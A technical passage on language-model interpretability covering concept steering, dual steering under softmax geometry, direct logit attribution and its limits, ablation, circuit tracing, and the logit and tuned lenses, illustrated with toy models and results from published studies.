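The toy model behaves this way because (1, 0) is the context direction for gender, which is perpendicular to the token direction for language. In their 2024 paper, Park and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let λ̄_W be the context direction of a concept W, and let Z be any concept separable from W. Replacing λ by λ + cλ̄_W then has two effects:

- Within every pair of words that differ only in W, the probability of the second word relative to the first rises with c.
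- Within every pair that differs only in Z, the relative probability stays the same for every c.

Both effects follow from the lemma in the previous section, because the intervention changes a pair's log-odds by c times the dot product of λ̄_W with the pair's difference vector.

Park and colleagues tested the theorem on LLaMA-2 using context directions computed from word pairs as Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, because pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. They had ChatGPT write contexts that should continue with "king", then added up to 0.4 times a direction to each context embedding. The male⇒female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. The capitalisation direction raised the log-odds of "King" against "king" and left those of "queen" against "king" almost unchanged. The French⇒Spanish direction had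 little effect on either.

For "Long live the", the unsteered model ranked "king" first, followed by "King", "Queen" and "queen". At a steering strength of 0.1, "Queen" and "queen" ranked first and second, and "king" was third. From 0.2 onwards "queen" was first, and by 0.3 "king" had dropped out of the top five. The rankings show that the theorem holds only approximately in a real model. A change of gender should not change the odds between "Queen" and "queen", but "Queen" was ahead at 0.1 and behind at 0.2.

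"Lady" entered the top five at 0.2, and "woman" and "women" joined it at 0.3. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns the odds within pairs.

### Fixed log-odds don't fix probabilities

In their 2026 paper on the geometry of the softmax, Park and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the earlier approach, since probabilities can change a lot while the log-odds that researchers check stay constant.

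Suppose the toy model again has the neutral token "friend", with the vector (0, 0). Its logit is always 0, but as λ moves from (−0.5, −1) to (0, −1), the sum of the other four exponentials falls from 6.960 to 6.172, so the probability of "friend" rises from 0.126 to 0.139. It returns to 0.126 when the move ends at (0.5, −1). The effect is larger when the starting embedding favors one gender more strongly. As λ moves from (−2, −1) to (2, −1), the probability of "friend" rises from 0.041 to 0.139 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0.041. Stopping at the midpoint therefore balances the genders, as intended, but also makes "friend" more than three times as likely as it was at the start.

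### Measuring distance by predictions

To avoid such side effects, we need a measure of how much a move of λ changes the whole prediction. The KL divergence between the predictions at λ and λ′ is the natural candidate, and for a softmax it has a simple form. The log of the ratio of a token's two probabilities is (λ − λ′)·γ(y) − A(λ) + A(λ′). Averaging this over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities at λ, gives

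KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

where φ(λ), the gradient of A, is the average unembedding vector under the prediction at λ. The right-hand side is therefore the height of A at λ′ above the plane that touches A at λ. Mathematicians call such a gap between a convex function and its tangent plane a Bregman divergence.

In the four-token model, A is the same at both ends of the move and φ at the start is (−0.462, −0.762), so the full move has a KL divergence of 0.462. Half the move has a divergence of only 0.111, about a quarter as much. For small steps Δ, the divergence is roughly quadratic:

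KL ≈ ½ Δ·Cov(γ | λ)Δ

Here Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. Equivalently, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after a small step is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with the same weights. A step that raises every logit equally gives zero divergence because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For half the move, the approximation gives 0.098.

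The average vector φ(λ) gives a second set of coordinates for the same predictions. If the differences between token vectors span all d dimensions, each λ has its own φ, and the prediction can be recovered from either. The covariance matrix converts a small step Δ in λ into a step of about Cov(γ | λ)Δ in φ. The context embedding λ can be any vector if we ignore the final normalisation, but φ must lie inside the convex hull of the token vectors because it is a weighted average of them.

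### Two ways to go halfway

A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually a curve in the other, so there are two natural ways to interpolate between contexts. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another gives "Paris" 0.01, "Berlin" 0.80 and "the" 0.19.

| | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway in λ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Halfway in φ | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |

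Averaging two context embeddings averages their logits, so each token's new probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities. A token that is unlikely in at least one context gets a low score, and tokens that are likely in both gain. Averaging the φ vectors instead mixes the two predictions, which keeps tokens that are likely in at least one context.

Park and colleagues found this pattern in a real language model. At the midpoint in λ between a context best completed by "Paris" and one best completed by "Berlin", both cities lost probability to words such as "the" and "called", whereas at the midpoint in φ both kept a large share of the probability. They found the same pattern in a CLIP model, which matches captions to pictures and also uses a softmax over dot products, with the caption's vector as λ and a set of pictures as the vocabulary. Between "a black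 dog" and "a white dog", the midpoint in λ favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog far more than either caption did, while the midpoint in φ favoured the pictures of black dogs and white dogs.

Interpolation in φ is not exactly a linear mixture of the two predictions, though the paper describes it as one, because the softmax bottleneck prevents a model from producing most mixtures. The midpoint in φ is the softmax distribution with the same average vector as the equal mixture. Of the distributions the model can produce, it has the smallest KL divergence from that mixture. In the four-token toy model, an equal mixture of a context where the next word must be "king" and one where it must be "reine" has the average vector (0, 0). The only softmax distribution with that average gives each of the four words 25%.

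### Dual steering

Suppose we have a linear probe for a concept, a vector β such that the probability of the concept depends only on β·λ. The usual way to steer is to add a multiple of β to λ. But β is a probe and λ moves by displacements, and there is no reason why adding one to the other should be the least disruptive choice. Park and colleagues propose adding the probe to the average vector instead, which they call dual steering:

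φ(λ_new) = φ(λ) + tβ

They prove that, among all context embeddings with a given probe value β·λ_new = c, the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original satisfies the equation above for some t. This holds because the gradient of KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ_new) with respect to λ_new is φ(λ_new) − φ(λ), and at a minimum under the constraint this gradient must be parallel to β.

A small total change in the prediction could still be the wrong kind of change. The second half of the theorem therefore assumes that the prediction factorises. After "He is my", for instance, the probability of "mother" should be the probability that the next word is female times the probability that it is a parent of either sex. "Friend" has no counterpart of the other gender, so its probability shouldn't involve gender at all. If the predictions factorise like this at the starting point and wherever the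 probe has its target value, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

(original probability of all gendered pairs) × (divergence in gender) + (divergence in everything else)

The target value of the probe fixes the first part, so minimising the total minimises the second part. Dual steering therefore changes everything other than gender as little as possible.

Suppose "friend" has its own dimension, with the vector (0, 0, 1), and the other tokens have a third coordinate of 0. The context embedding λ is (−0.5, −1, 0), and φ is (−0.404, −0.666, 0.126). Dual steering raises only the first coordinate of φ. When that coordinate reaches 0, λ is (0, −1, −0.12). The negative third coordinate lowers the logit of "friend" just enough to keep its probability at 0.126, and the totals for English and French also stay the same. If "friend" stays at (0, 0) in two dimensions, no coordinate can make this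 adjustment. Dual steering then raises "friend" to 0.137 instead of 0.139, but slightly lowers the total for French.

Plain addition moves probability to neutral words for a related reason. When the added vector is a difference between context embeddings, plain addition also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two predictions in reverse order. In this order, the divergence in gender is multiplied by the steered probability of the gendered pairs. Moving probability from the pairs to words like "friend" reduces this product, so the minimum tends to lie where neutral words have gained probability.

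The factorisation is a strong assumption. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *FishBack* that it holds exactly when all the word pairs for a concept have the same log-odds. The toy model meets this condition because both pairs differ by (2, 0). In a real model the differences are only roughly parallel and have different lengths, so the guarantee about side effects is approximate. The first half of the theorem doesn't depend on this assumption.

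### Small steps, and what happens near certainty

Dual steering can't simply add tβ and look up the matching λ, because φ(λ) + tβ may lie outside the convex hull of the token vectors, where no prediction exists. The algorithm takes many small steps instead. At each one it solves

(Cov(γ | λ) + αI)v = β

for v, moves λ a fixed distance along v, and recomputes the covariance. With α = 0 this would follow the exact path. The formula resembles the 2024 direction Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, except that the covariance now weights tokens by their probability in the current context instead of counting the whole vocabulary equally.

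The exact version fails when the model is nearly certain. If only "father" and "uncle" have any real probability, the covariance describes variation between those two words and contains nothing about the direction from "father" to "mother", so the equation has no solution. The constant α (0.005 in the experiments) makes the matrix invertible. Where the covariance is much smaller than α, the equation reduces to αv ≈ β, so the algorithm uses plain addition until the female words have enough probability to affect the covariance noticeably. This would happen in the four-token model at λ = (−5, −5), where "king" has a probability of 0.9999 and the variance along the gender direction is only 0.0002.

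Computing the full covariance at every step would be slow with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Park and colleagues used only the 20,000 most likely tokens, which made almost no difference, and solved the equation with 20 iterations of a method that doesn't require building the covariance matrix.

### Tests on words and pictures

The language tests used Google's Gemma-3-4B and contexts from web text. Their concepts were three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and English⇒French. The image tests used MetaCLIP-2 with coloured shapes and photographs, and concepts such as dog⇒cat. Each probe was estimated as the difference between the average vectors of two groups of contexts, using either λ or φ.

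They compared dual steering with plain addition at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of side effects:

- the total probability of all the word pairs for the concept, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions, with the two words of each pair merged into one
- the change in the ranking of these merged outcomes, with more weight on those that were likely at first

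Dual steering did better on all three in the main comparisons. When the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" was steered toward third-person verbs, plain addition gave much of the probability to "to" partway through, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat⇒dog, plain addition made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result partway through, while dual steering moved probability from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle.

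The main comparisons used probes computed from φ, which puts plain addition at a disadvantage because such a probe isn't a displacement of λ. With the difference between average context embeddings, which is a displacement of λ, plain addition kept the total probability of the word pairs nearly constant for several concepts and also had a low KL divergence. It also tends to do well when the word pairs already have almost all the probability. Even then, it sometimes changed the rankings more than dual steering did. The experiments didn't include the 2024 direction, so they don't show how much the context-dependent covariance adds to the fixed one.

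Dual steering also depends on a good probe. The theorem assumes that the concept's probability is the same at every point with the same probe value, but this turned out to be false. At a given probe value, steered embeddings usually had a lower probability of the concept than embeddings of real contexts. This is a natural risk of looking for the smallest change in the prediction, because doing so tends to favor ways of raising the probe's value without changing the predicted words much.

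### Steering towards a higher score

The same covariance is also useful when the goal is a high score from an outside judge and no concept direction is given in advance. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces MISVO, a method that adds a separate vector to the context embedding at each position of a response. MISVO generates a batch of responses, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to favour the higher-scoring ones. It subtracts a penalty equal to the quadratic approximation above, with the covariance averaged over the unsteered model's responses.

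They tried four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on ordinary prompts, scored by a reward model, and three of them on programming problems, scored by unit tests. Each method could generate the same number of responses, and its result was the best one. MISVO had the highest average in six of the seven combinations, counting one tie with simply sampling from the unsteered model. A smaller experiment with 100 prompts and a 1.2-billion-parameter model compared different penalties:

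| Method | Reward | KL divergence over the response |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without steering | 8.89 | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The covariance penalty cut the divergence by 71% compared with unpenalised steering and gave a higher reward. The comparison with the length penalty is less informative, because that penalty was so strong that it almost prevented steering, and a weaker one might have done better. The quadratic approximation is accurate only for small steps, and a divergence of 47.5 is not small, even spread over up to 512 tokens. For the ordinary prompts, the reward model that guided the steering also scored the responses, so steering may have raised the score partly by exploiting that model's flaws.

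### Carrying the geometry to earlier layers

In practice, researchers usually steer the residual stream in a middle layer, where the softmax formula doesn't apply directly. Wang and colleagues extend the formula with the Jacobian J, the matrix of how strongly each number in λ responds to a small change in each number of the earlier vector h. A small step δ in h moves λ by about Jδ, so its cost is

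½ δ·Gδ, where G = Jᵀ Cov(γ | λ) J

A probe β at the output becomes Jᵀβ in the earlier layer. The smallest step, as measured by G, that changes the probe's value by a given amount points along G⁻¹Jᵀβ, with a small regularising term as before. If h is λ itself, J is the identity matrix and this is the direction of a dual steering step.

In GPT-2 Small, G is very uneven across directions. By one measure of how many directions matter, a typical context uses 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions, and the share is smallest in the early layers. A step in most directions of the residual stream therefore hardly changes the next-token probabilities, while a step in a few directions changes them strongly.

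Wang and colleagues compared their method with five established steering methods on three changes of verb form. They adjusted each method's strength until the target verb form had the same probability, then measured the KL divergence among all the other tokens. On GPT-2 Small, the other methods' typical divergence was 1.4 to 6.5 times as high as theirs. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where they had to approximate G, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as high in early and middle layers. Adding the average difference between two groups of activations came closest to the new method on GPT-2 Small, and had lower divergence in almost a third of cases. These figures leave out cases where either method failed to reach the target.

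Repeating the procedure with the identity matrix in place of G tests how much of the gain came from G. The substitution raised the divergence by a factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, 1.8 on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant, because G is less uneven there and ignoring it has less effect.

Picozzi found the same dependence on depth in 11 models from six families, including some that aren't transformers. Because G is known before the intervention, one can predict how many times as much disruption a step along the plain gradient will cause as a step corrected by G. Across about 3,500 measurements, the actual ratio was typically 0.97 times the predicted one. It fell further below the prediction for larger interventions.

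When he recalculated both directions after every small step, the plain path accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the corrected one. These ratios are much larger than FishBack's, but the baseline here is the raw gradient for each prompt, which few people use for steering.

Recalculating the direction for every prompt also takes a lot of computation. Picozzi therefore computed one vector from four prompts, using a G averaged over four unrelated reference prompts, and added it unchanged to eight new prompts. It shifted the average response in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, goal and strength he tested. Continuations of the reference prompts changed about 3 to 6 times less than with an uncorrected vector. Because those same prompts supplied G, the experiment doesn't show how well the vector protects predictions on other text.

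## Dividing a token's score among the parts of the network

The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added to it. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so every logit splits into one share for each part of the network. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

### The split

With RMSNorm, λ is g ⊙ h / s, where s is the root mean square of h. We can multiply the gain into the token vectors instead and write γ′(y) = g ⊙ γ(y). Then

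λ·γ(y) = [e·γ′(y) + a₁·γ′(y) + m₁·γ′(y) + … + m_L·γ′(y)] / s

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of h, which is the same as subtracting each term's mean from that term. Its bias b adds a separate term, b·γ(y), to the score.

The attention terms split further, because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head's output is a weighted sum over positions. Suppose a head gives position j the weight α_j, and its output matrix W_O maps the value vector v_j at that position to a vector of d numbers. Position j then contributes α_j (W_O v_j)·γ′(y) / s through that head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums such terms over stretches of a prompt to compare how much two sources of input each add to a token's logit.

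The first toy model, with "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", has three parts. Its final stream is (1, 7), s is 5 and the gains are 1.

| Part | Vector added | Share of "king" | Share of "queen" | "king" minus "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attention layer | (6, 2) | 1.6 | −0.8 | 2.4 |
| Feed-forward layer | (−6, 6) | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| Total | (1, 7) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

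The feed-forward layer adds nothing to the logit of "king" but raises the logit of "queen" by 2.4, so it lowers the log-odds of "king" against "queen" by 2.4. The logit of "king" alone doesn't reflect this effect, so the difference of two logits is a better score to divide among the parts of the network. The difference also doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of the token vectors. Adding (3, 0) to all of them would change the feed-forward layer's share of the "king" logit from 0 to −3.6, but wouldn't change any prediction or the last column.

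Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used such differences to find which context words determine a grammatical choice. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Splitting this difference by position doesn't fully separate the words' contributions, because in later layers the vector at "report" also contains information from other words. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each vector comes from each input word. If the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and an input word makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, that word gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits. For "has" against "have", the method correctly identified "report", the head of the subject, as the relevant word. On a set of grammar tests, logit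 shares identified the relevant words more reliably than gradients or word deletion. Correcting for the mixing helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

### Straight from input to output

The method goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who left out normalisation and feed-forward layers and multiplied out the rest of the network into a sum of paths from input tokens to logits. The shortest path runs directly from the current token's input embedding to the unembedding matrix and contributes the term e·γ(y). This term has one value for each pair of current and next tokens, so its values form a V-by-V table and don't depend on any other token in the context.

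In the transformer without layers described earlier, this table is the whole model. In deeper models, the other paths also predict part of the statistics of adjacent words, so the table covers the rest. This often includes pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

In a one-layer model, each head adds another V-by-V table, which gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of every possible next token. The current token affects how strongly the head attends to each token, but it doesn't change the table. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the errors "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because attending to "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" whether the current token is "in" or "at".

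The direct path can be strong in large models too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies how models choose between plus and minus signs in mathematics. In the formulas that Qwen-2.5-72B writes, the sign often follows the token "})". Scored on its own, this token's input embedding favours minus over plus by 4.87 logits, close to the average of 4.80 measured at the start of the network over 230 solutions. About half of 25,000 sampled tokens favour minus, so the preference isn't a general property of the embedding table. Middle layers cancel this preference, and the model settles on a sign only near the end of the network.

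### The divisor depends on every part

The shares add up exactly only if s keeps the value it had in the actual run. If we remove a part from the final stream, s changes, and so do the shares of all the other parts.

In the toy model, the logit of "king" exceeds that of "King" by 2.8, and the starting vector's share of this gap is −0.4. Removing the starting vector widens the gap to only 2.83, rather than the 3.2 expected from its share, because the stream becomes (0, 8) and the divisor s rises from 5 to 5.66. In general, if removing a part changes a token's logit to L′ and the divisor from s to s′, the part's true direct effect on that logit is its attributed share plus L′(s′/s − 1).

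*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The researchers then replaced the divisor in each LayerNorm with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The error fell to zero because the two calculations are the same when the divisor is constant. A control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms intact had an error of 58%.

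The 49% applies to the logit of the correct token alone. According to the formula, the error grows with the remaining logit, including any offset that all tokens share. Subtracting one logit from another cancels that offset, so the error in a logit difference may well be smaller. An earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), compared projections onto the unembedding matrix with measured direct effects and found the same pattern, with differences only in magnitude.

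Removing the LayerNorms raised the loss on held-out web text only slightly compared with the control, by 0.067 in GPT-2 Small and 0.025 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. But it made the models overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

The entropy neurons described earlier are part of the reason, because they act by increasing the divisor s and have no effect when it is constant. Their share of every logit is close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found them in GPT-2 Small by looking for neurons with large output weights but a small, nearly equal effect on all logits.

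To see when entropy neurons matter, researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model becomes very confident because it can predict each token from the first occurrence, and the activation of several entropy neurons changes. When the researchers kept one neuron's activation from rising above its average during the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron normally makes the model less confident, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right but prevents a very large loss when it is wrong.

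Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons but not entropy neurons.

### Which layers write a wrong sign?

Agarwal and colleagues used attribution to study solutions in which a model does all the arithmetic correctly but writes one wrong sign. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where a plus belonged and got 323 instead of 83. They collected such errors, along with correct solutions, from five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The problems were 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

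They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign, then divided the difference between the two signs' logits among the layers. In most of the models, a few feed-forward layers near the end accounted for most of the difference. The table gives the average contribution of one such layer in each of four models, for determinants in which the model wrote a plus. A positive number means the layer favoured plus, and a negative one means it favoured minus.

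| Model and layer | Plus was wrong | Plus was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 | 2.99 | 3.38 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 58 | −0.98 | 2.30 |

Layer 75 in Qwen pushes towards minus whether the model outputs a plus or a minus. When Qwen outputs a plus, layer 77 has pushed strongly towards plus. Layer 79 in Llama strengthens whichever sign already has the higher score. Largely the same layers produce correct and wrong signs, so the attribution doesn't reveal a separate mechanism for errors.

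The researchers then tested the layers by ablation (disabling part of the network and running the rest). They replaced a layer's output with its average. Replacing one layer at a time hardly changed the written sign's lead over the other sign, except in Llama's last layers. Replacing five layers together reduced Llama's lead by 4.25 logits for determinants and 7.09 for integrals. In Phi-4, replacing the 15 layers with the most credit reduced the lead by only 1.34, compared with a typical lead of 17.8.

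Agarwal and colleagues attribute the weak effects to redundancy and to later layers compensating for the loss. The choice of ablation may also contribute. If a layer pushes towards minus in nearly every case, its average output does too, so replacing its output with the average keeps most of that push.

A stronger intervention gave equally uneven results. The researchers subtracted three times the part of each selected layer's output that lies along a "minus" direction, which reverses that part and doubles its size. This corrected or flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama's integrals, but only 4 of 108 in Phi-4's. It also changed all 24 correct minus signs tested in Llama's integrals. Attribution had located the sign decision in late layers in both models, but this didn't predict how easily an intervention could change it.

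### Direct and total effects

A part's direct effect on a token's score is the change it makes through its own term in the final sum. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later layers' terms, so the direct and total effects can have opposite signs.

Suppose the toy model's feed-forward layer reverses the sign of whatever the attention layer wrote in the first coordinate and always adds 6 to the second. Its output is still (−6, 6). Without the attention layer, the feed-forward layer would write (0, 6), the final stream would be (1, 5), and the log-odds of "king" against "queen" would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, even though the attention layer's share of them is 2.4. The feed-forward layer's share of −2.4 is just as misleading, because all of it is a response to the attention layer.

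A part can also have a small share of the score but a large total effect on it. It may write information that a later head moves to another position, or change where later heads attend. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that scoring such a part directly against the unembedding vectors picks up a side effect and can give an illusory interpretation. If a feed-forward layer acts through a later head, one should multiply its output by that head's value and output matrices before multiplying by the unembedding matrix.

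Ablation includes the effects of these indirect routes, so it can test whether attribution has found parts that matter. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, applied this test to heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer doesn't repeat the fact's wording. For example, the model has to answer "Yuki" from a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower. They scored each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the positions of that sentence, minus what it adds from an equally long stretch elsewhere. A head that attends strongly to "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki" gets a score near zero.

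In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced answer quality (measured by ROUGE-L, the overlap with the correct answer) from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by the best earlier method, which is based on where heads attend, reduced it to 0.292. Recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic didn't get worse.

Disabling heads that write in the answer's direction may lower the answer's logit by construction, so Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that contribute strongly to the same logit from other parts of the text. The quality stayed near its original level. When they ranked individual heads by a causal test instead of by score, only 2 of the top 10 in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B were the same. A head's score is therefore a poor guide to its individual effect, although the high-scoring heads matter as a group.

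Ablation can also mislead, as the toy model shows. Removing a part that normally does a lot changes little if later layers make up for its absence. A small effect can therefore mean either that the part is unimportant or that the network has a backup.

### Tracing the indirect routes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extend the split backwards from the logits to include indirect routes. They train a substitute for the feed-forward layers that is made of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their actual values and add a correction for the substitute's errors. Each feature's input, like each logit, is then a sum of shares from earlier features, input embeddings and corrections.

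The result is a graph that runs from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the most likely next tokens. The direct link from a feature to an output token has a weight equal to the feature's activation times a dot product. The dot product is between the token's unembedding vector and the vector the feature writes, after that vector has passed through the fixed attention and normalisation. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote words with the right letter in the right place. Those features lead to a feature for "DAG" and to the logit of the "DAG" token.

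To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the links and scale them so that each node's incoming links sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these links, the influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

On 20 prompts, this influence predicted how much removing a feature would change the output better than the feature's direct link to the logit, which in turn was a better predictor than the feature's activation alone. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library for applying the method to open-weight models.

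The graphs don't show why a head attends where it does, because they take the attention weights as given. In the graph for the "DAG" example, "National" has hardly any influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing the attention weights.

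## Reading earlier layers through the unembedding matrix

The residual stream has d numbers after every layer, so we can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it before the network has finished. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this technique and called it the logit lens. If h_l is the residual stream after layer l, the lens computes

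P_l(y | x) ∝ exp(norm(h_l)·γ(y))

At the last layer, norm(h_l) is λ(x), so the lens gives the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, the lens gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing.

For "Long live the", the first toy model, with "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", gives these probabilities:

| Point in the network | Residual stream | king | queen | King | Queen |
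|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, −1) | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| After the attention layer | (7, 1) | 0.564 | 0.034 | 0.378 | 0.023 |
| After the feed-forward layer | (1, 7) | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.023 |

The attention layer puts "king" ahead of "King", and the feed-forward layer then makes "queen" the runner-up.

### GPT-2 from the first layer to the last

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Before the first layer, the lens returns the current token, because GPT-2 uses one table for input and output. After one layer, the distribution is already closer to the final prediction than to the input. The next few layers give either nonsense, such as "Garland", or shallow guesses with the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the token that the model will finally choose usually ranks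 near the top, and the later layers reorder the leading candidates.

For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and in later layers gives the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it first gives "million" and then a comma. The correct word was "billion", so the lens's guesses converge on the model's final prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

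Another test used a short text about the meanings of "plasma", in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the information somewhere, since it copies the word. At the position of the first "plasma", the lens ranks the word unusually high through the layers, which may reflect how GPT-2 stores rare words for later copying.

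### Why the lens works at all

The training loss depends only on the final prediction, so earlier layers don't have to be readable through the unembedding matrix. Suppose the toy model's attention layer left the stream at (−1, 7), which is (7, 1) rotated by 90 degrees. A feed-forward layer adapted to rotated vectors could add (2, 0) and still reach (1, 7). The model's prediction would be the same, but the lens would rank "queen" first after the attention layer. Two models with identical predictions can therefore give different lens readings.

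nostalgebraist offers two reasons why real models mostly don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer does extra work to change them. Developers also usually train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Under such a penalty, one change of size 1 costs 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total. This favours many small steps towards the output.

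*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a third reason, adapted from an argument about image classifiers. To a first approximation, the final loss is the loss of the lens at some early layer plus, for each later layer, the dot product of that layer's update with the gradient of the loss. Training lowers the final loss by making these dot products negative, so each layer should tend to improve the lens's prediction.

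In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update had a negative cosine with the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, but nearly all were below −0.0006, and only 5% of random vector pairs with that many dimensions have a cosine that low. Removing any single layer except the first barely raised the loss, which suggests that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates.

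### Where the logit lens fails

Some models don't follow these tendencies. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when it is modified to keep the last transformer layer. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens ranks the current token first in more than half of the layers, which gives no information about the next token.

The lens can also be biased, systematically favouring certain tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of the smallest Pythia model they compared and those of a Pythia model 75 times its size.

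One cause is that later layers may add a vector whose mean is far from zero, and the lens leaves out this mean. Another is that the coordinates drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate the residual stream, and the covariance of the other dimensions changes gradually from layer to layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct both problems with a "translator" for each layer, a d-by-d matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

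P_l(y | x) ∝ exp(norm(A_l h_l + b_l)·γ(y))

The translator's vector supplies the missing constant, and its matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The translator starts as the identity, so the lens is initially a logit lens. Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction, without changing the model or its unembedding matrix. Learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would take V × d numbers instead of d × d, and in tests it trained more slowly and often gave worse predictions.

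"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports results from translators trained for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Training a full set takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and finishes in less than an hour on eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity throughout, including on BLOOM. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence.

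Earlier work found that when the worked examples in a prompt have wrong answers, the logit lens's predictions at an early layer can be more accurate than the model's final prediction. The tuned lens showed the same pattern in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had been unusable.

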